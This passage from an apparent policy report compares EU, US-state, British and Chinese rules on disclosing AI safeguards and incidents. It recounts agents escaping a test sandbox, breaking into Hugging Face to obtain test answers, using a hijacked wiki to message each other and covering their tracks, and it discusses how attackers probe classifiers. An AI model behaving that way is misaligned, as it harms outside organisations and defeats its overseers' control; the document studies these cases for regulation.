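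Independent evaluators get access to models rather than documents. Unless a model is similar to one already judged safe, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories set the criteria for choosing evaluators and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators may therefore learn and publish details about a safeguard that the signatory would have left out of its public summary.

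### The AI Office's powers and the Hugging Face incident

The AI Office could not enforce any of this for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained enforcement powers, including the power to request information, access models, and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have another year, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

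The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. On 29 August, the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests for information about systemic risks, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. More than 30 providers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests followed incidents over the summer in which models under test broke into other organisations' systems.

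In the best known of these, described in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable unreleased model found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to do any of this.

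Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but did not know whose model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had entered through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the platform's data processing, then moved through its internal systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said one of its models was responsible.

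The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The initial report must include the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of the model's role, the developer's response, and any recommendations for the authorities.

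The developer can send two other items later: an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and any related patterns found in monitoring, such as earlier near misses. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The complete report is due within 60 days after the resolution.

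For the Hugging Face breach, the later items matter most. A regulator would want to know whether the sandbox was weak or the agents were unusually capable, because only the second would suggest that other developers' sandboxes might fail too. OpenAI published a 38-page report on 26 August after working with the security company CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). A regulator would also want to know about warning signs. According to the article on Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. If that is right, it is the kind of near miss the Code requires developers to include.

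Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable, though similar incidents in future may not be, and notes that OpenAI did tell the AI Office. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to an article of the Act that exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. On that reading, a developer's most capable and least protected models would fall outside the Act while it kept them in the laboratory.

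The exemption may not settle this case, because if either of the two models was already on the EU market, the duty to report could apply to that model. The Code also goes further than the narrow reading of the Act. Its signatories, including OpenAI, commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its recitals include development before release. But companies sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and it is unclear what the AI Office could do if a company broke a commitment that the Act did not require.

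In October, it emerged that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the Hugging Face breach and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Office asked about security, external evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches this far.

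Reporting currently depends heavily on the company's own judgement of what is serious, as two other OpenAI cases show. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident happened in the spring, and the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Its spokesman said companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take, and that such reports "are not just a tick-box". In the RubyGems incident, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be to require one.

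### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They cover catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

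The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows what these laws require. A large developer must publish a framework that describes in detail how it sets danger thresholds, applies mitigations, decides whether they are adequate, uses outside testers, protects its models from theft, and manages the risks of models it uses internally. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results, and gives the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The table compares these requirements with the EU Code.

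| | EU Code | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment techniques | Training method in outline, full model specification, limitations of each mitigation | No specific requirement |
| Measures against misuse | Description of all safety mitigations and why they are robust enough | General approach to mitigations; intended uses and restrictions |
| Safety evaluations | All relevant results, methods and random samples | Summaries of risk assessments and results |
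| Monitoring | Described where it serves as a mitigation; patterns linked to a serious incident | How the developer identifies and responds to incidents; summaries of risks from internal use |
| Main reader | AI Office | The public |
| Permitted redactions | Only what national security law requires | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws |

A developer could satisfy the state laws by describing its approach to mitigations in general terms and summarising its test results in a few sentences, without explaining how it aligned a model or how often its classifiers fail. However, the state laws are more helpful than the EU Code on out-of-domain use, because they make a model's intended uses available to the clinic.

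American and European rules also differ greatly on redaction. American developers may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists the same four grounds for California. In New York and Illinois, the developer must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. The New York act does not require developers to send that text to the state, so an official who doubts a redaction has only the company's description to judge it by, while the AI Office would usually have the passage itself.

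State officials receive two things that the public does not see. The first is a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the company uses internally. In California, companies file it confidentially through a portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which describes it on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal risk assessments. The California State Assembly's analysis records the change to confidential summaries and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The summaries do cover models that the EU may be unable to regulate before release, but a company that assesses the risk only briefly will have little to summarise.

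The second thing developers must hand over is a report of any "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days, and the other two states allow 72 hours. A California notice only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The developer does not have to name the safeguards that failed or explain why they did.

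Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach would have qualified even for this. The three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four types require actual harm, such as an injury or the realisation of a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, that it did so outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and that this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

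The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have used every available means of solving the task without trying to hide anything. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the condition about the test's purpose is arguably met. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since a break-in that injured nobody and did limited financial damage falls far short of mass death or $1 billion in losses. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often could not tell whether an incident meets such conditions without the information a report is supposed to provide. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, and of failures that reveal dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone was harmed. They would also give agencies the power to investigate and to specify what a report must contain.

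New York has gone some way towards the last of these. Its act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law and lets it write regulations. The office may consider requiring more information after an incident, or having companies send it their frameworks. It could therefore ask for something closer to the EU's root-cause analysis without new legislation. Lawmakers softened other parts of the act before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

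All three states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless made reasonably and in good faith. A true statement can mislead, so a company that advertised its biological classifiers while leaving them off for some users might break this rule. Someone would first have to discover the violation, though, and *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

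*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a group that the Carnegie Endowment assembled, reads the law more favourably. In its account, SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and lets public bodies verify their claims. Nobody yet knows which practices work, so a law that prescribed them now might prescribe the wrong ones. Disclosure also produces evidence for better rules later. The report treats some important choices as still open, including how detailed the published frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that California needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. ARI objects to largely the same weaknesses. The writers know the subject from several sides, since one has gone to work for California's Office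 of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic.

From January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent safety auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law, signed in July 2026, as the first to mandate such audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the company has published. The company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. It pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

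The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If a framework says that classifiers screen all traffic for requests about biological weapons, an auditor with access to the records could discover that the classifiers skip contractors' chats. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the classifiers work well, so a company could pass by keeping weak commitments. This gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, although the auditor must also assess their internal controls in detail.

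Illinois officials will normally see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either office asks for access to the report, the company can still redact it. But another section exempts any unredacted audit report in their possession from public-records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. Illinois generally keeps sensitive details from the government by having a private firm read them, whereas the EU Code gives them to the government.

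New York and Illinois both allow a federal standard to replace some of their requirements. New York would let developers report incidents under equivalent federal rules if they sent the state a copy. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own act only if that standard also required comparable audits. The federal government has not published its voluntary testing framework, so the framework gives companies no public standard to use in place of state requirements.

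### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary access. This can let it examine a safeguard more directly than any document would, as it did when it tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Its testers could look for limitations that the developer had missed and so would not have described in a Model Report to the AI Office. But the company decides which models to share, when, and with how much information about how they work. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly withholding models from the institute, which cannot demand access as the AI Office can for a model that the Act covers.

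In China, providers must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, setting out what the assessment should cover. Much of the document covers politically forbidden and discriminatory content rather than weapons or cyberattacks.

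The document is nevertheless more specific about safeguards than any of the Western rules. A provider must keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set of questions and no more than 5% of the second. These thresholds in effect set a minimum catch rate and a maximum false-flag rate, neither of which the EU's Measure 7.3 specifies. They are easy to check, but a provider that writes its own questions can write easy ones, and a fixed set is a poor test of how the model handles users who keep rephrasing a request until it works.

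TC260-003 requires providers to submit the assessment report when they file. They must also maintain the keyword list and the question sets, but the standard itself does not require them to submit either. Local filing instructions have called for both as attachments. Officials who have the questions can run the test themselves instead of relying on the provider's score. They also hold the list of keywords that trigger each provider's filter, which would show anyone who obtained it what to avoid typing.

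## Three views on how much to disclose and to whom

The European, American and Chinese rules differ partly because people disagree about whom to trust with the details of a model's safeguards. Some want developers to tell a regulator almost everything in confidence and the public much less, which is roughly what the EU Code does. Others want developers to publish by default, and the American state laws are closer to this view, though they allow generous redactions. Many developers prefer to keep the details private and report only their conclusions. Few people need to apply one view to every kind of information, since someone can consistently want a developer to publish its classifier's error rates but keep the training examples secret.

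### Tell the regulator in confidence

Advocates of confidential reporting argue that a report safe for everyone to read will leave out things an official needs, so developers should write a fuller report for fewer readers. Kolt and colleagues develop this approach in the most detail and explain why developers would resist it. Rivals might learn commercial secrets, news of incidents or weaknesses could damage a company's reputation, and a report could give somebody grounds to sue. No company wants to take these risks if its competitors don't.

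Differential disclosure is their main protection for trade secrets. Competitors who read a report on a safety incident, for example, would learn about the hazardous use but not about the model's architecture, training methods or data. Developers could also tell only some government agencies about a dangerous biological capability. This would reduce the number of places the information could leak from, but also the number of officials who could put the evidence together.

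Developers could protect their reputations by taking their names off reports that go to competitors and outside experts, while officials would still see who wrote them. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it describes. Because there are so few companies at the frontier, readers will often guess correctly.

For liability, they propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects companies from liability "arising from participation" in the scheme, like those in environmental and financial regulation. A narrow rule would stop people from suing a company merely because it filed a report, while a broad one would excuse the harm that the report described. If a developer reported that its biological classifier misses requests in some languages, did nothing about it, and somebody then exploited the gap, the broad rule would protect the developer because it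 had reported the problem. It would therefore have little reason to fix the classifier. The quoted wording suggests the narrow rule, which would leave developers with much of their original worry, since a claimant could still learn from the report what the company knew.

Confidentiality also removes a check on honesty, because journalists and researchers cannot contradict a statement they never see. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a law could punish negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, and that independent auditors could help detect it. For a voluntary scheme, which has no such penalties, they suggest something like a bond, where companies pay in advance and get the money back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. This would also reassure each company that the others intended to keep participating.

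Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, applies a similar division to an earlier stage, before a company starts training a model. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open with the public about how they manage risk, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share the more sensitive details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Belfield asks what these promises should mean before training starts.

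His clearest example is security. A company would tell the public whether it thinks its protections are good enough to meet its commitments. It would tell the government which of five recognised security levels it works at and how it secures its buildings, staff and networks. He is less decisive about the training data, the planned dates, the amount of computation and the capabilities the company expects. For each, he sets out what the public would gain and what a competitor might learn, and says that somebody must weigh the two. But he is firm that only trusted parties should get the full account where publishing it would increase risk.

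Belfield also says that disclosing several kinds of detail together lets a regulator check a developer's forecast of how capable a model will be. The length of a training run, the computation it uses and the size of the dataset should roughly predict the model's capabilities, so a regulator with these figures can ask questions when they don't fit the forecast. A regulator could check safeguards in the same way, for example by comparing the number of conversations a classifier flags with the number of reviewers.

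Belfield thinks the paperwork would cost little, since companies already hold all of this information and a training run is far more expensive than a document about it. He expects no competition law problems when a company shares the information with the government or the public. Problems are more likely when a select group of competitors exchange sensitive information privately, which is close to what Kolt and colleagues propose for mitigations. Belfield would limit such exchanges to what is necessary or send them through a third party or a government.

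In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, Microsoft goes beyond sharing documents and calls for a law requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. Its president, Brad Smith, said on 8 December that voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Microsoft argues that these models may have new capabilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that are especially valuable for testing them. That expertise and data are a strong argument for a confidential channel. Testing whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon, for instance, requires someone who can recognise a correct answer, and much of that knowledge is classified.

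Microsoft separates mandatory reports of defined critical incidents from the "protected sharing" of vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signs. The distinction makes sense because protection matters more for near misses, which a developer can easily forget if nobody else noticed them, than for a large break-in, which is hard to hide for long. Microsoft also wants legislators to give governments powers in advance that they could use gradually, from demanding more information and testing to limiting computing power if necessary. Microsoft, which has its own interests in the outcome, wants governments to build on standards that industry has already developed and to involve industry experts from the start, although officials would keep the final say.

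The best reply to these arguments is that confidentiality hides the regulator's failures as well as the company's secrets. If officials misread a report, or ignore it because they want a national company to win a race, nobody outside will know. Under the unpublished White House framework, for example, Americans cannot tell what officials test for or what happens when a model does badly. Kolt and colleagues themselves doubted that any government was ready for the role, and they listed misuse by the intended recipients among the dangers of reporting. A regulator could meet part of this objection, without revealing how a safeguard works, by publishing which models it examined, what it asked the developer to change, and whether the developer did so.

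### Publish by default

People who favour publication think that a few officials will miss things that thousands of outside researchers would find. They also suspect that secrecy often protects weak practice more than it protects the public, who would suffer if a safeguard failed and cannot learn how good it is without publication. Security engineers cite the old principle that a sound defence should still work when the attacker knows about it.

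Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, call transparency about AI companies "an essential public good". They argue that outsiders can't easily test whether a safeguard works unless the developer explains which risk it is meant to reduce. For example, a researcher who knows that a company uses refusal training to prevent help with weapons, and not only that it takes safety seriously, can try to break the refusals and report the result.

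Others value publication for what it allows later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the hope behind the law as building an "information infrastructure" for future AI policy. Akerman, a law firm, compares Illinois's law to the rules for companies that sell shares. The state makes developers publish what they do about catastrophic risk and lets everyone else judge, rather than deciding itself which models are good.

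Supporters of publication have gotten less disclosure than they wanted. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model passed a danger threshold, what they did in response, and whether they could still shut the model down in an emergency. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with an earlier bill and lists requirements to disclose testing among the provisions lawmakers dropped.

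Wan and colleagues' index measures how much companies publish voluntarily. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public about its main model. The third edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies, which scored 41 on average. Five of the points concern a developer's protection against theft and the measures it adds after the main training, which include both alignment techniques and safeguards.

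| What the company had to make public | Companies that did, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The measures it added after the main training | 8 |
| Which risk each measure addresses | 5 |
| How well the measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of those measures | 0 |
| How it protects the model from theft | 8 |

Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned four of these five points, AI21 Labs and Amazon three, Google and Writer two, and DeepSeek and Mistral one. Alibaba, Meta, Midjourney and xAI earned none. The average score was 37%. Most companies thus disclosed that a measure exists, few disclosed how well it performs, and none released what an outsider needs to check the claim. The companies disclosed far more about what their models could do. Twelve of the 13 published tests of capability, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.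 Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since good capability scores help sell a product, while published risks may expose a company to lawsuits.

The average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to 41, but this exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items, made others stricter, and scored several companies for the first time. A better sign of declining openness is that only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft was among those that declined. The scores also describe models from the first half of 2025, before California's law took effect. The law now requires the large American developers that scored zero to publish at least something about their safeguards.

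The index gives some support to the idea that outside pressure gets companies to disclose more and does little harm. Of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024, according to an earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures, and the researchers say that some did so because they were asked to for the index. The eight included Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security, but they asked only for a general account, so their evidence doesn't cover the finer details that an attacker would want.

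IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes from results like this that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, but that is doubtful for frontier developers. IBM told the researchers that one of its models cost about $10 million in total, a small fraction of what a leading model costs. A company with a smaller model has less for rivals to copy and probably fewer dangerous capabilities to describe. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle, which suggests that frontier companies face similar pressures regardless of their views on openness.

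Critics of publication can make the more basic objection that the index measures whether a company has published something, and a company can accurately describe a safeguard that it does not always use. Anthropic earned four of the five points for mitigations during the eleven months when its biological classifiers did not run on contractors' chats. Outside researchers can test the product they buy, but they have no access to contractors' accounts or internal models. Defenders of publication could answer that people know about the gap because Anthropic published a document disclosing it, which the company might have written less frankly, or not at all, if nobody had expected one.

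A developer also cannot limit who reads a published detail or withdraw it later, so attackers have it for as long as the safeguard stays in use. Knowing this, a developer will write cautiously, and its lawyers will remove whatever a claimant could use. A regulator that reads only the published version may therefore learn less than it would have in private. This objection is much weaker where developers both publish and report privately. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU Code, who report to the AI Office in confidence, published slightly more than other companies. However, the researchers gathered most of their information before the reporting began, so this shows only that more open companies were somewhat more likely to sign.

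### Keep the details in the company

On this view, a regulator needs to know whether a model is safe enough, and can learn that from the developer's conclusion and a general account of how it was reached. The developer understands its own system best. Sharing the details creates more copies that could be stolen or that officials could lose, and a government that receives everything may be slower to notice what matters.

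The obstacles that Kolt and colleagues list are a fair account of what developers fear, since the research took place inside Google DeepMind. The most obvious is commercial secrecy. Belfield reports that companies worry a rival could use training dates, amounts of computation and details of data to work out their costs and planned releases, then bring forward a competing product. Disclosing alignment techniques would reveal even more about what makes a model pleasant to use. Another obstacle is legal liability, for copyright infringement as well as injuries. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Belfield adds that some companies may be hiding evidence that they took protected work.

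A subtler argument is that a duty to report test results will lead to fewer tests. Suppose a developer thinks a new test has a one-in-five chance of revealing a serious weakness. If the result stays private, the developer can fix the problem quietly, so the test is worth running. If the developer must report the result, the test also brings a one-in-five chance of delay, bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. A developer that never runs the test has nothing to report and can truthfully say it knows of no problem. Kolt and colleagues include this among the obstacles.

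Microsoft proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to run tests as well as report the results, so they could not choose to skip testing. A developer could still test carelessly, by giving its testers too little time or the wrong tools. To catch this, the regulator would have to know how the testers worked, which is the kind of detail the company wanted to keep to itself. The argument about discouraging tests is therefore a good reason for safe harbours, but not for reporting only conclusions.

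The most damaging reply comes from events in 2026. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," said Alan Chan of GovAI, a research institute (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan was not hostile to the industry, and had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. He said that companies often run models internally before much safety testing and without the usual safeguards, and that the evaluations they publish may not represent how people actually use the models. Anthropic's models were running without the public versions' monitoring and classifiers when they broke into three companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing before they reached Hugging Face.

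In these examples, a developer could have reported in good faith that its monitoring was adequate, and a regulator that received only this conclusion could not have found the mistake. But the same briefing gives some reason to doubt that a regulator with all the records would have done better. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to read the agents' logs "super, super unreliable", and his colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to cover their tracks.

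Some companies also give weaker reasons for secrecy than others. One company that declined to take part in the index said this kind of openness does not suit a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

### The constitutional objection

American developers have a further argument that companies elsewhere lack. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, and this protection extends to companies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the result of a challenge depends heavily on which of three standards a court applies.

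| Standard | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | To commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | To "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

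Courts usually applied the lenient *Zauderer* standard to laws requiring businesses to disclose facts. That changed after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law that required pregnancy centres to tell visitors about their services, partly because abortion is controversial. Companies now argue that many other subjects are controversial too. Courts have since rejected compulsory cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones.

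xAI has brought the first important test for AI. It sued to stop California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* standard and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. California defends the law as serving an important public interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*,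 reported.

A duty to publish safety information may be harder to defend than AB 2013, which concerns data. The closest precedent is a Californian law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. The Ninth Circuit blocked it because it made businesses "opine on" the risk of harmful content. California, New York and Illinois require developers to assess the risk that their models will contribute to a catastrophe and to publish a summary, which is also an opinion about a contested risk. But the children's law dealt with the harmfulness of other people's speech, which raises worries about censorship that a biological classifier does not.

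Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to connect the facts to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. A November 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling fits this advice fairly well. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The match is not exact, because indirect emissions are also facts.

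This advice is a problem for anyone who wants developers to report only conclusions. A state may have more trouble compelling a judgement, such as a statement that a model's risks are acceptable, than a fact about a product, such as the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches. A legislature that wanted its law to survive in court might therefore ask developers to publish the figures they most want to keep private.

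The objection also limits how legislators write disclosure laws more than it rules such laws out. Even in *AI and the First Amendment*, a discussion published by the investment firm a16z, one speaker expected challenges to government-required warnings and disclosures to be the weakest kind, so long as the company does not have to voice opinions it may disagree with. Confidential reports to a regulator require less public speech from a company, which should help the government's case. They may still be open to the objection, since the children's law also concerned reports. American constitutional law does not limit the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents.

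### Where the facts would decide

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much say the public should have over risks that private companies create. Many of the arguments also rest on factual claims that evidence could support or undermine.

The case against publication depends most on whether knowing about a safeguard helps someone defeat it. Developers have little reason, other than commercial interest, to withhold descriptions and error rates if attackers would gain almost nothing from them. But if even rough performance figures help attackers find weak points, publishing by default is riskier than its supporters admit.

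Alignment techniques raise a different issue because other developers may copy them. Kolt and colleagues' plan to show mitigations to all participating developers is wise only if its safety benefits outweigh the help it gives careless or hostile competitors.

Safety evaluations may lose value when people share them, because developers can train on the questions. How much evaluators can publish or safely give to competitors depends partly on how quickly this happens and whether fresh or private questions prevent it.

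Confidential reporting works only if governments can keep the material secure and use it for safety, not for purposes such as building weapons or helping favoured companies. It also assumes that the regulator needs its own copy of the material. If inspectors could examine a classifier or a training record at the company, they could check the developer's conclusions without taking a copy.

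## Whether knowledge of misuse safeguards helps attackers

Long before AI classifiers existed, security engineers argued about whether knowing how a defense works helps attackers. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy, and that its capture by an enemy should cause no trouble. Engineers now usually state his principle as a requirement that a system stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Modern ciphers meet this standard. Anyone can read how a cipher with a 128-bit key works, but an attacker without the key would have to search about 3 × 10^38 possibilities. Keeping only the key secret also makes leaks easier to repair, because the owner can replace a stolen key, while a stolen design may mean replacing every machine that uses it.

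Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Most AI safeguards have nothing that works like a key. An attacker who obtains a complete copy of a classifier can try disguised requests on it until one passes. Customer checks come closer to the standard, because someone who knows that a company gives vetted biologists wider access still needs a vetted biologist's account. People who cite Kerckhoffs in favour of publishing safeguards are therefore citing a standard that classifiers do not yet meet. The principle is advice to designers. It gives regulators a reason to distrust a safeguard that works only while it is secret, but it doesn't imply that publishing the details of such a safeguard would be harmless.

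### When secrecy helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, law professor Peter Swire (2004) noted that computer security experts said "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers and spies said "loose lips sink ships." He set out conditions under which each group would be right.

His model has five factors: how well a hidden defence works the first time an attacker meets it, how many attacks there will be, how much attackers learn from each one, how much they tell each other, and whether the defender can change the defence before the next attack. Secrecy is most valuable when attacks are few, attackers learn and communicate little, and a first attack would probably succeed if the attacker knew about the defence but fail otherwise. Secrecy is also more valuable when the defence is hard to change, because a single leak does lasting damage, whereas a defender who can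 change it easily can restore the surprise after each attack.

Secrecy suits a minefield because few people attack it, those who find a mine by accident rarely pass on what they learned, and the army cannot quickly lay it again. It is less suitable for software that millions of people own, since attackers can test their own copies as often as they like and post what they find, and the maker can send everyone a repair. Real cases are often less clear, and Swire's model includes no method for weighing one factor against another. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) points out that he rates the factors only as high or low, without numbers.

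The table applies these factors to four safeguards on a model that customers use over the internet.

| Safeguard | What an attacker learns by trying | How quickly the developer can change it | Value of keeping details secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier threshold | Whether each request passed | Quickly, by changing a setting | Low for the number; high for the classifier itself |
| Trained refusal | Which requests the model declines | Slowly, by retraining | Low, except for weaknesses not yet repaired |
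| Training-data filtering | What the model doesn't know | Very slowly, by repeating much of the training | Low, except for the list of removed documents |
| Monitoring rule | Usually nothing until the company acts | Quickly, once someone sees the need | High |

An attacker can roughly locate a classifier's threshold by sending a request, seeing whether it passes, and rewording it. Others can then copy the wording that worked. Keeping the threshold secret therefore gives little protection. Account bans protect the classifier more, because they limit how many attempts one person can make.

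Users can see when a model refuses their requests, but a developer can keep a particular failure of the model's refusal training secret for a while. The developer has some reason to do so, because retraining a model takes much longer than adjusting a classifier's threshold.

Monitoring rules benefit the most from secrecy. A customer who sends suspicious messages for a month and hears nothing doesn't know whether the rule missed the messages or an investigator is reading them. Swire thought secrecy helped the defender a great deal in surveillance, as Shostack + Friends Blog also notes, and monitoring AI use after the fact is a kind of surveillance.

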